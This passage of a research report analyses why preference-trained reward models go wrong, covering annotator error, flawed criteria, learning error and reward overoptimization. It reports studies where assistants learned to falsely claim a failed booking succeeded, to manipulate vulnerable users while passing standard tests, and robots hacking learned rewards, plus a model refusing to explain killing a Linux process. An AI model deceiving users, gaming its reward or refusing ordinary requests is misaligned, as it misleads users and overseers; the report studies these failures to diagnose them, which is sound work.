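As with flattery, whether immediate feedback counts as annotator error depends on the question it is meant to answer. Liang and colleagues call such feedback inaccurate and blame the limits of human foresight, which makes it sound like annotator error. The 3.74 is a true report of how satisfied customers felt, but it is wrong as a judgment of how helpful the advice was wherever customers didn't know that the chatbot's claims were false.

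The facts about the products were already settled when the customers gave their first rating, but harm that has not yet happened is harder to treat as missing information. If "enough information" included everything that happens later, every disappointment would count as an annotator error, and the term would no longer help developers decide whether to retrain annotators or change the question.

### Four kinds of user approval

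Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They attribute the resulting harmful behavior to "imperfect feedback", which they say could come from a liking for validation, short-sightedness, limited knowledge or deliberate sabotage. Their four test settings involve different causes of imperfect feedback.

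In one case, the assistant tries to book a flight and the booking tool fails, but the user can't see the failure. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The user's approval is an annotator error if the criterion is whether the assistant did its job, as with the concealed installation failures that Lang and colleagues studied.

In the therapy setting, users say they want to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and approve when the assistant encourages them. They have read the whole response and know what they are approving, so their ratings accurately reflect their approval. The mistake is treating approval as a measure of benefit. The same applies to the political setting, where the assistant learned to agree strongly with extreme opinions.

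In the last setting, people are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they try it, they enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, and the harm comes after the rating, so the assistant learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, and they didn't test real users, so their results can't show how common such behavior would be.

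They also varied how many users in the therapy setting would reward harmful encouragement. When only 2% would, the assistant learned to recognize those users from background details and gave them harmful encouragement, while responding appropriately to nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training. The problem arose even though the ratings accurately recorded what each simulated user liked, and a developer who checked only average behavior would have missed it.

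In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a breakup message. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, including when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. But when users had acted on the AI's suggestions against their own values, the thumbs-up rate was well below average.

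This contrast suggests that ratings reflect harm only once the user has noticed it. However, the method partly creates the contrast, because the classifier identified the last group largely by their expressions of regret. Users also rated whole conversations, so the ratings don't show whether they would have preferred a different response.

In the same work, the researchers used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing from more responses barely changed how often the model picked a disempowering one. We would expect this result if the training labels contained little information about users' long-term independence, but also if they contained opposing preferences that cancelled out.

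Thumbs-up labels can also mislead a reward model even when users' approval is what developers want to measure. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the development of chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers found that users often skip the thumbs-up button when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so a model trained on these ratings favored wordy answers over clarifying questions. Users also tend to press the button at the end of a conversation, when flattering goodbyes are common. They may sincerely have liked the conversation, but the model learned to favor flattery.

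### A robot arm that learned to spin

It is hard to prove that a reward model has learned the wrong objective from correct labels unless researchers know the intended objective. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated robot tasks that each came with a programmed reward, which they treated as the intended objective. The tasks were to touch a target with a jointed arm (called Reacher), feed a person with a spoon and scratch an itch on a person's arm.

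The researchers recorded 324 attempts at each task, from expert to completely random, and labeled all 52,326 pairs by which attempt earned more of the programmed reward. Every label was correct, and the criterion left nothing out. They then fitted a reward model to the labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, tested it on pairs from new attempts, and trained a robot to maximize the model's scores.

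| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the robots' behavior higher than the behavior of robots trained on the true reward, so the problem was not simply a failure to learn.

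In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses. But in the recorded attempts, faster movement happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose touching the target is worth three points and each unit of speed adds a tenth of a point. Between recorded attempts whose speeds differ by two units, speed changes the score by only 0.2 and rarely affects which one scores higher. At 50 units, far faster than any recorded attempt, speed adds five points, which is more than the arm would get for touching the target.

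The feeding robot's error involved a feature that was relevant to the task. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so a spoon further along the path was almost always closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction, even after the spoon had passed the mouth. It therefore scored moving the spoon behind the person's head higher than feeding them. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved performance on Reacher, but it couldn't correct this error.

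Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because they exhibit the problem. On another task, making a simulated animal run, reward models trained on the larger datasets ranked the good and bad behavior more or less correctly. The experiments show that correct labels can produce a badly wrong objective, but not how often this happens.

In a further test, the researchers hid all information about the food from the reward model. The labels still took spilled food into account, but the reward model could fit them only with features such as the spoon's position. The robot trained with this reward model brought the spoon close to the mouth after spilling the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. With the food information restored, the success rate was 97%. That is higher than the 60% in the table, so the two tests evidently used different setups.

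A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food either. The robot could do the task without that information, but the reward model couldn't learn what the task was without it. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment had a similar problem because they never received the passages.

### When a few mistakes make it worse

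Tien and colleagues also tested imperfect labels. They simulated annotators who chose according to Bradley-Terry probabilities, gave less weight to the early part of each attempt, flipped 10% of their labels at random, or skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor. The robots performed much worse, while the reward models' test accuracy stayed high.

The Bradley-Terry annotators mislabeled less than 3% of pairs, yet collecting more of their labels seemed to make the robots even worse. For the kinds of differences the pairs contain, random flips at that rate should barely shrink the score gaps, and a larger dataset should average them out. But training led the robots to behavior that no pair contains, and this reasoning doesn't cover how a reward model extends its scores to such behavior.

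Comparing the learned rewards with the true one supports this explanation. On the recorded attempts in the feeding task, the reward learned from imperfect labels was closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.136) than the one learned from perfect labels (0.165). On the behavior that appeared during the robots' training, the reward learned from perfect labels was closer (0.130, compared with 0.164 for imperfect labels).

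The annotators who skipped pairs made no mistakes. The reward model trained on their labels was at least as accurate in testing as the one trained on complete and perfect labels, yet the robot trained with it did far worse. Skipping comparisons between two bad attempts reduces the data's coverage. A developer who discards pairs of bad responses to save annotators' time may be taking the same risk.

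Coverage can be poor even in a tiny problem. Yan and colleagues built one with eight prompts and eight possible responses, with exactly one right response for each prompt. An ideal annotator compared the right response with two randomly chosen wrong ones. The labels involved at most 24 of the 64 combinations of prompt and response, so the reward model had to extrapolate scores for at least 40. Both the reward model and the policy trained on it ended up far from the best possible, which Yan and colleagues attribute to poor coverage and disturbances during training.

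### More optimization, lower quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known test with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of these pairs and then optimized language models against the smaller models' scores.

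The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimization, which Aouad and colleagues define as the stage when raising the learned score lowers the true one. They note that the same rise and fall occurs in DPO.

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in the gold score is

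best-of-N selection: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the reward model and its data. With best-of-N selection, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates per prompt. With more candidates than that, the reward model's scores would keep rising while the answers users received got worse.

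Learning error is the remaining explanation for the fall in the gold score. Every label matched the gold model's ranking, which rules out annotator error, and that ranking was also the objective, which rules out an incomplete criterion. Larger reward models and more labels raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, although with fewer than about 2,000 labels the reward models did little better than chance.

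Gao and colleagues also explain why independent random error in the scores would not be enough. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus noise, and both follow a normal distribution. If you measure each from its average, then

expected true score = learned score × variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

If the variances are equal, each extra point of learned score brings half a point of true quality. Selection therefore improves quality by less than the score increases, but never makes it worse. Quality can decline only if the noise has a different distribution, or if errors become larger or more common in the high-scoring responses that optimization finds. The arm's speed is an example of the second case.

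Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models and added a version in which 25% of the labels were wrong. Overoptimization occurred with and without the wrong labels. They then trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, and used the lowest of the five scores for each response. With best-of-N selection, this prevented overoptimization and improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% without the wrong labels and 75% with them. The wrong labels therefore seem to have made the single models easier to exploit.

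All five models were trained on the same labels, so they disagreed only where the labels didn't determine the score. The method works because few responses can exploit five different models at once. It doesn't protect against a mistake that most annotators share, because all five models will probably learn it.

### Substitutes in recent reward models

Developers usually can't measure their objective directly, but *CharacterFlywheel* describes a case that came close. Its developers wanted people to engage with their chatbots, and could measure engagement by giving different versions to different users. The reward model scored version 12 higher than the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from users, a much higher win rate than usual, yet the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. On prompts from internal testers, version 12 scored higher only 43.7% of the time. The developers concluded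 that they had optimized too hard, and now treat 65% as the upper limit for a safe win rate.

This is a learning error relative to what the developers wanted. Separately, engagement may not be good for users, so a reward model that predicted it perfectly could still serve them badly.

Other recent analyses suggest that reward models often rely on several substitutes at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favored features such as length and jargon more than people did. When they looked for the source in the training data of widely used reward models, they found differences between the preferred and rejected responses that would let a reward model rely on those features.

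Correcting one such bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how a correction for length can redirect optimization toward features that tend to accompany length, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. Longer responses are also sometimes better. In earlier work that the paper cites, two methods of reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

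*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that leading reward models can favor the writing style of particular language models. It suggests this is probably because much of the text in public preference datasets comes from a few model families. An assistant could then score higher for a familiar style, whatever the quality of its answers.

A habit that looks like a reward-model bias can have another source. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a chatbot whose average number of emojis rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The reward model couldn't have rewarded emojis directly, because the developers removed them all from the text before it was scored. They concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on.

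### Why held-out accuracy can't rule this out

Developers normally check a reward model on labeled pairs held out of its training. Lambert and Calandra report that accuracy on these pairs often peaks at 60 to 75%. Their objective-mismatch argument is that developers assume this accuracy, the reward during training and the final evaluation of the assistant rise and fall together, although each measures something different and nobody has shown that they do.

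One example of objective mismatch is a version of Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Annotators may have correctly preferred responses that refused violent requests, and the reward model may then have learned to treat the word "kill" as a sign of violence. But instructions that rewarded too much caution could have had the same effect. The term "objective mismatch" covers both possibilities, so it doesn't identify the cause of the failure.

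If the labeling criterion omits accuracy, the held-out labels don't reflect it either. A reward model that has learned to follow the criterion exactly, and so prefers pleasant falsehoods, would score 100% on those labels.

Testing on held-out pairs can also fail to reveal a learning error, because those pairs usually come from the same collection as the training pairs. Suppose annotators always choose the accurate answer, and the user is mistaken in only 2% of pairs. A reward model that favors agreement with the user would score 98% on held-out pairs, even though it would prefer the inaccurate answer every time the user is mistaken. If 20% of the held-out labels were also flipped at random, that model would score 78.8%, and a reward model that favors accuracy would score 80%.

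Held-out results are still somewhat useful. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss, a measure similar to accuracy, withstand optimization about equally well, regardless of model size or the amount of training data. But all their reward models learned from one gold model's labels on similar responses. When Tien and colleagues varied the quality and amount of the labels, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behavior than others with 98.5%.

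The responses also change as developers train new versions of a model. In the *CharacterFlywheel* project, a reward model trained on labels collected up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of that month's choices between responses in fixed conversations, but only 57.2% of October's. For choices that people made while chatting with the model, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance. The developers had kept their annotation guidelines largely unchanged.

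## Can the labels alone show which cause is at work?

Whether a preference label is a mistake can depend on what the annotator was trying to get, which the dataset doesn't record.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behavior and infers what that person wants. They describe the person in two parts. The reward R gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner p turns a reward into a policy, which is a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. If π is the person's policy, then

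p(R) = π

The program can observe at most π, from which it has to work out both p and R. This is like trying to find two numbers when you know only their product.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward. Then p(R) = π whichever R we chose. So even if we knew someone's behavior completely, we could not rule out any reward.

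### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The planner in the proof is absurd, and the usual way to reject absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. By that measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

| What the person wants | How the person acts |
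|---|---|
| Nothing (every reward is 0) | Follows π regardless of the reward |
| To do exactly what π prescribes (reward 1, otherwise 0) | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly what π prescribes (reward −1, otherwise 0) | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Any explanation has to reproduce π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π itself. The explanations in the table need only that program and a few extra lines. A realistic explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, it has to account for why an irrelevant number seems to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That makes it longer, although this step is an informal argument, not a proof.

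Simplicity also can't tell a realistic reward from its opposite. Suppose p and R describe a person well. Replace R with −R, and replace p with a planner −p that reverses the sign of any reward before doing what p would have done. The two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The new program is little more than two minus signs longer than the original. It describes a person who wants the opposite of what we thought and is very bad at getting it.

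These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation has the shortest program, but they would need to know the realistic explanation first.

### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose annotators compare a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one, and 70% of their labels favor the confident one. The instructions ask only which answer they would rather receive. The annotators may care only about accuracy and mistake confidence for a sign of it, in which case the labels are systematic errors. Or they may notice that the confident answer is wrong but choose it anyway because they value confidence more than accuracy. Then the labels are correct, and developers who wanted accuracy asked the wrong question.

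Both explanations can fit every label. Suppose one group of annotators values both accuracy, worth one point, and a confident tone, worth 1.85. A second group values only accuracy, also worth one point, but a confident tone makes an answer seem more accurate to them by an amount worth 1.85 points. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same predictions for both groups.

| Comparison | Gap | Share choosing the first answer |
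|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong, or hesitant and right | 0.85 | 70% |
| Right or wrong, equally confident | 1 | 73% |
| Confident or hesitant, equally accurate | 1.85 | 86% |

The predictions match for every other pair too, so collecting more labels or more varied pairs can't separate the explanations, although better coverage can correct a learning error. A reward model fitted to these labels will give a confident tone 1.85 points in either case, so ordinary preference training in effect treats whatever consistently sways annotators as something they value.

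### Why better prediction isn't enough

In a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to extract from this table any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considered the problem wide open.

Christiano argues that modeling the person's mistakes is the main part of the task. A perfect model of the annotators in the example would choose the confident wrong answer 70% of the time, just as they do. To do better than the annotators, developers have to decide which of the annotators' choices to disregard, and a model's accuracy in predicting those choices doesn't show which ones. He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple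 model of their errors is roughly right. That exception probably covers comparing two short sums but not judging which answer will help a frightened patient.

An experiment in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between predicting choices and understanding them. The researchers simulated people moving through small grid worlds in search of rewards, some with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. They then trained a neural network on this behavior to learn both how the simulated people planned and what rewards they were seeking.

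When the network started out imitating an ideal planner, the rewards it inferred were good enough to earn 86% of the maximum on average. The network without that starting point inferred rewards that earned about 3%, but it was better at predicting what the simulated people would do in new layouts. For people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the other network. A developer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with much worse rewards.

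### How much do modest assumptions restore?

The theorem allows any planner, including one that nobody seriously believes in, where annotators want the worst answer and consistently fail to choose it. Shah and colleagues' starting point amounts to assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want, and this was enough to recover most of the reward in their simulations.

How much we can infer from an agent's choices depends on what we assume about how it chooses. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), if we assume just that the agent eventually learns to act almost optimally, we can generally infer only its favorite action in each situation. If we assume that it chooses better actions more often, as Bradley-Terry annotators do, we can estimate the whole reward. If we know someone's bias, their choices can even reveal more than a rational person's would.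 In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards they value more, while an overly optimistic person heads for the one they prefer despite the risk.

But assuming that annotators are competent doesn't settle why they preferred the confident wrong answer. Annotators who mistake confidence for accuracy still act sensibly, given what they believe. If anything, the assumption favors the explanation that they value confidence, because then they make no mistakes.

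The argument also assumes that the observer sees only behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confident play, that his hand is better. These opposite motives lead to the same call. We could tell which one she has by examining how she reaches her decision, if we understood what was going on in her brain. In practice, we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards.

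Developers can do something similar by giving annotators the facts. Annotators who mistook confidence for accuracy should switch when they learn that the confident answer is wrong, while those who value confidence should keep their choice. If we assume people endorse the corrections they make after seeing the facts, we can usually tell the two groups apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann would reply that this assumption is normative. Alice's policy π already includes what she does when she knows the cards. To learn her motive from those choices, we have to assume that they reveal what she wants, and no observation can establish that. An annotator who changes a label may be deferring to the researcher. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Their behavior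 doesn't show which of their answers was the mistake.

This reply is correct, but it matters less for preference labels than for human values in general. The definition of annotator error already treats the label a person would give with enough time and information as the better one, so anyone asking whether annotators made errors has accepted most of the assumption. The open questions are how much information is enough and how to present it without steering the answer.

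Giving annotators a specific criterion narrows the problem further. If the instructions put accuracy first, choosing a confident wrong answer over a correct one is an error whatever the annotator values, and developers can count such errors with an answer key. The developers still won't know whether the annotators missed the mistake or ignored the instructions.

Kaufmann and colleagues treat the theorem as a limit on learning from demonstrations and argue that interactive questions can separate preferences from irrelevant noise. This works for random slips, but repeating a question doesn't expose an annotator's false belief. Developers have to ask about the belief directly or give the annotator the facts.

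Lang and colleagues prove that if developers knew annotators' beliefs, unlimited labels would determine the value annotators place on each outcome, apart from a constant and a remaining ambiguity. This ambiguity can still lead to harmful behavior in the hidden installation errors example, but it disappears in the one with needlessly long logs. When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about annotators' beliefs cause only small mistakes about their values. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), sketches how developers might use AI models to estimate those beliefs.

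### A voting rule nobody chose

Real annotators also differ. In the example, some may mistake confidence for accuracy while others value confidence itself. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input. An annotator's identity, instructions and momentary lapses can be hidden context.

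Ordinary preference learning provably combines the different influences on the labels by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score. Apart from a small technical correction, fitting ends when each response's total predicted wins equal its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the response with the highest Borda count also gets the highest score.

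Suppose annotators compare three answers to the user who believes in antibiotics: a blunt correction, a gentle correction and an evasive answer. Of these annotators, 60% rank the answers in that order, and the other 40% put the gentle correction first, the evasive answer second and the blunt correction last.

| Answer | Against blunt | Against gentle | Against evasive | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
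| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Evasive | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The blunt correction beats both other answers, but the reward model scores the gentle one highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that wins every head-to-head contest. The gentle correction may well be the better choice. But if the developers had left the evasive answer out of the dataset, the blunt correction would have scored highest, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

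*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO follows the same rule and that its results depend on which responses developers sample, even with unlimited data. In one of the paper's examples, raising a third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. However, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF instead follows the majority on each pair if only one person labels each pair.

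Comparisons also omit how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to the 80% of users with high incomes, worth −1 to them, and worth +10 to the rest. Mentioning the grant has an average value of +1.2 but loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out even though no annotator has made an error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. The Borda count does give that ranking if hidden context acts like the same random noise on every response, which is roughly how random annotator errors act.

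Hidden context can also come from the developers. Annotators labeled part of HH-RLHF for helpfulness and part for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both parts doesn't receive the criterion for each pair as an input. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. Even if every label was correct by its own criterion, mixing them produced an objective that neither set of instructions described.

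"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" reports that a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels can be detected from the labels alone. Its reward models give each response a range of scores instead of one, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses themselves. That share was 89% for the helpfulness labels, 77% for the harmlessness labels and 53% for the two combined. A low share suggests that something hidden is affecting the labels. But the paper's definition of hidden context includes irrational choices, so the share doesn't reveal whether annotators had different instructions, different values or different false beliefs.

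### What a diagnosis needs besides the choices

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, identify two inexpensive additions that would make labels more informative. They consider anonymous labels that force a choice between two responses, and prove that no test on such labels can reliably separate wavering, lasting disagreement and the absence of a preference. If 70% of labels favor the confident answer, any of these groups could have produced them:

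| Annotators | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, choosing it 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always choose it and 30% never do | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always choose it and 60% have no preference | 42% | 30% | 60% |

Developers can tell the three groups apart if they also ask the same annotator the same question twice, to see how much of the disagreement lasts, and let annotators decline to choose, to see how many have no preference.

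Neither addition shows whether a firm choice is mistaken. The second row could describe two groups with different tastes, or a 70% majority that shares a false belief. To distinguish these cases, developers need to know what annotators believed when they chose, or what they would choose after learning the facts.

To diagnose objective misspecification, developers also have to compare the criterion with what they wanted the model to do, and annotators can't report that intent if nobody told them about it. To find a learning error, developers also need the reward model's scores on pairs where the intended lesson and the suspected shortcut favor different responses.

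## Which tests tell the causes apart?

Suppose developers find that their assistant agrees with users who believe antibiotics cure the flu. To learn why, they can question people again, examine the reward model and its training data, or change the data and retrain. No single test separates all the causes, but each cause predicts a different pattern of results.

Developers should start by running the same sycophancy test just before and just after preference training. If the assistant agreed with mistaken users equally often before training, the labels didn't create the sycophancy, though they may have failed to remove it.

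The answer can depend on the test. Two studies measured how often the open model OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. Yang and colleagues found that the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% during preference training, so most of the sycophancy was already present. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports a rise from 12% to 32% at the same stage.

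The likely reason is the difference in pressure. In the first pair of figures, simulated users escalated from a simple objection to one with a citation. In the second pair, they made one short challenge to a multiple-choice answer, such as "Are you sure?" A model that already gives way 60% of the time has less room to get worse. Developers should therefore test several levels of pressure before they rule out the labels as a cause.

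### Questioning people again

Showing annotators the same pair again days later, with their earlier answer hidden, detects random error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, then repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If every change were a random error, each label would have a 20% chance of being wrong, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The real rate of random error is probably lower, since a change to "about the same" apparently also counted as inconsistent.

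When comparisons were repeated, strong preferences held 74% of the time and slight ones 59%, so the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on strong preferences. With so few repeats, though, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The measured consistency of annotators also depends on how close two ratings must be to count as a match. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating came within one point of the original, even with the responses in reverse order. On a five-point preference scale, a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

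Ghafouri and colleagues suggest related checks for other unstable answers. Rewording a question exposes preferences that annotators construct on the spot, and randomizing the order of the responses exposes annotators who settle for the first acceptable one. None of these tests detects a firmly held false belief or faulty instructions.

Collecting more labels of the same kind also tests for random error, because a habit the model learned from a few labels that were wrong by chance should fade. A habit that persists must have another cause. But fading doesn't prove that the original labels contained mistakes, since a larger batch also includes more of the rare pairs in which the user is wrong. If the reward model had too few of those pairs to learn from, the new labels would correct a learning error.

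Developers can test for annotator error directly by having experts relabel the pairs under the original criterion, with more time and with tools such as web search. The experts shouldn't see the original labels. If their labels mostly match the originals, the annotators applied the criterion correctly. If not, the corrections show what kind of error the annotators made.

If experts reverse 20% of labels both where the user is right and where the user is wrong, the errors are unrelated to agreement with the user and look random. If they reverse 5% where the user is right and 40% where the user is wrong, the annotators were leaning toward agreement. Developers who relabeled only pairs with mistaken users would miss this distinction, because every error on those pairs favors agreement.

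Researchers who compare annotators with experts should also count reversals, where the two groups prefer opposite responses, separately from ties, where only one group calls the responses equal. Yan and colleagues compared the groups on 209 pairs and found consistent judgments 70% of the time. Only 4.5% of the pairs were reversals, and the other mismatches were ties.

Finally, experts can relabel the pairs under a revised criterion, for example one that ranks accuracy above warmth. If they now reject the answer that agrees with the user, the original criterion left something out. But the revised criterion can easily predetermine this result by accident, because experts told never to prefer agreement will comply whether or not the developers wanted that. Developers can reduce this risk by first judging some pairs themselves, without written instructions, and checking that the revised criterion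 leads to the same choices.

Labels can be wrong even when the criterion is good. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model labeled responses in place of annotators, using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Adding a rule against sycophancy would be pointless, because the constitution already has one. The result suggests systematic error in the labels, although sycophantic responses may also have had other qualities that the constitution favors.

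### Examining the reward model and its data

Developers can compare the reward model's scores with annotators' choices on pairs that isolate the behavior, such as two equally long and polite answers, only one of which endorses the false belief. If the reward model scores the endorsing answer higher more often than annotators choose it, the difference is a learning error.

These pairs need to separate harmful agreement from appropriate agreement. An AI grader may help, since the one Bhattacharjee and colleagues used matched people's judgments on about 92% of 299 examples.

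The mix of topics also affects an audit's result. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for more validating responses grew from 7.8 percentage points when the stakes for the user were low to 16.3 when they were high. In HH-RLHF, it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. An audit of only casual questions would therefore understate the preference in Chatbot Arena and overstate it in HH-RLHF.

Developers should then check whether the training data contained such pairs. If it didn't, the reward model couldn't have learned how to judge them from the labels, and its scores must come from generalizing some other pattern.

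The last test is to correct the labels and retrain. If the habit disappears after experts correct labels under the original criterion, annotator error was a cause. If it disappears only after they apply the revised criterion, the original criterion was at fault. If it persists after both corrections, the reward model is probably still learning from something that accompanies the better responses. Developers should also retrain after removing or changing the same number of randomly chosen pairs, since any change to the data can alter a model's behavior.

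*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* runs nearly all of this sequence. In OLMo 3's preference data, when exactly one response in a pair endorsed the user's premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. The labels therefore favored correcting false premises. Only 11 pairs, or 0.004% of the data, involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not give up a right answer in any of them.

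The labels still caused the change. In half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred response, and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. A model trained on this half gave way 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected labels on every pair, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. Across 15 pairs of response-writing models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. In this report's terms, this is a learning error, because the labels were meant to convey quality, but the trained models also learned a habit of the model that wrote the better answers.

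| Test | Random error | Systematic error | Objective misspecification | Learning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat pairs to the same annotator | Answers change | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same |
| Collect more labels of the same kind | Habit fades | Habit persists | Habit persists | Habit persists unless new labels improve coverage |
| Experts relabel under the same criterion | Corrections are unrelated to the habit | Corrections mostly go against the habit | Few corrections | Few corrections |
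| Experts relabel under a revised criterion | Little further change | Little further change | Labels turn against the habit | Little further change |
| Compare reward model with labels on isolating pairs | Both usually favor the right answer | Both favor the habit | Both favor the habit | Reward model favors the habit more |
| Look for such pairs in training | Few pairs, mixed labels | Labels favor the habit | Labels favor the habit | Pairs are rare or absent |
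| Retrain on corrected labels | Habit fades | Habit fades | Habit fades only under the revised criterion | Habit persists |

Honest disagreement can look like systematic error, because in both cases annotators repeat their answers and more labels don't change the split. But when the disagreement is honest, experts who know all the facts will also disagree with one another.

### An audit with invented figures

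Suppose developers assemble 400 new pairs in which one response agrees with a mistaken user and the other corrects them. For each pair, they record which response the reward model scores higher, which most annotators on a large panel prefer, and which a panel of experts prefers under each criterion. The figures here are invented.

| Judge | Agreeing response wins | Drop from the row above | Cause |
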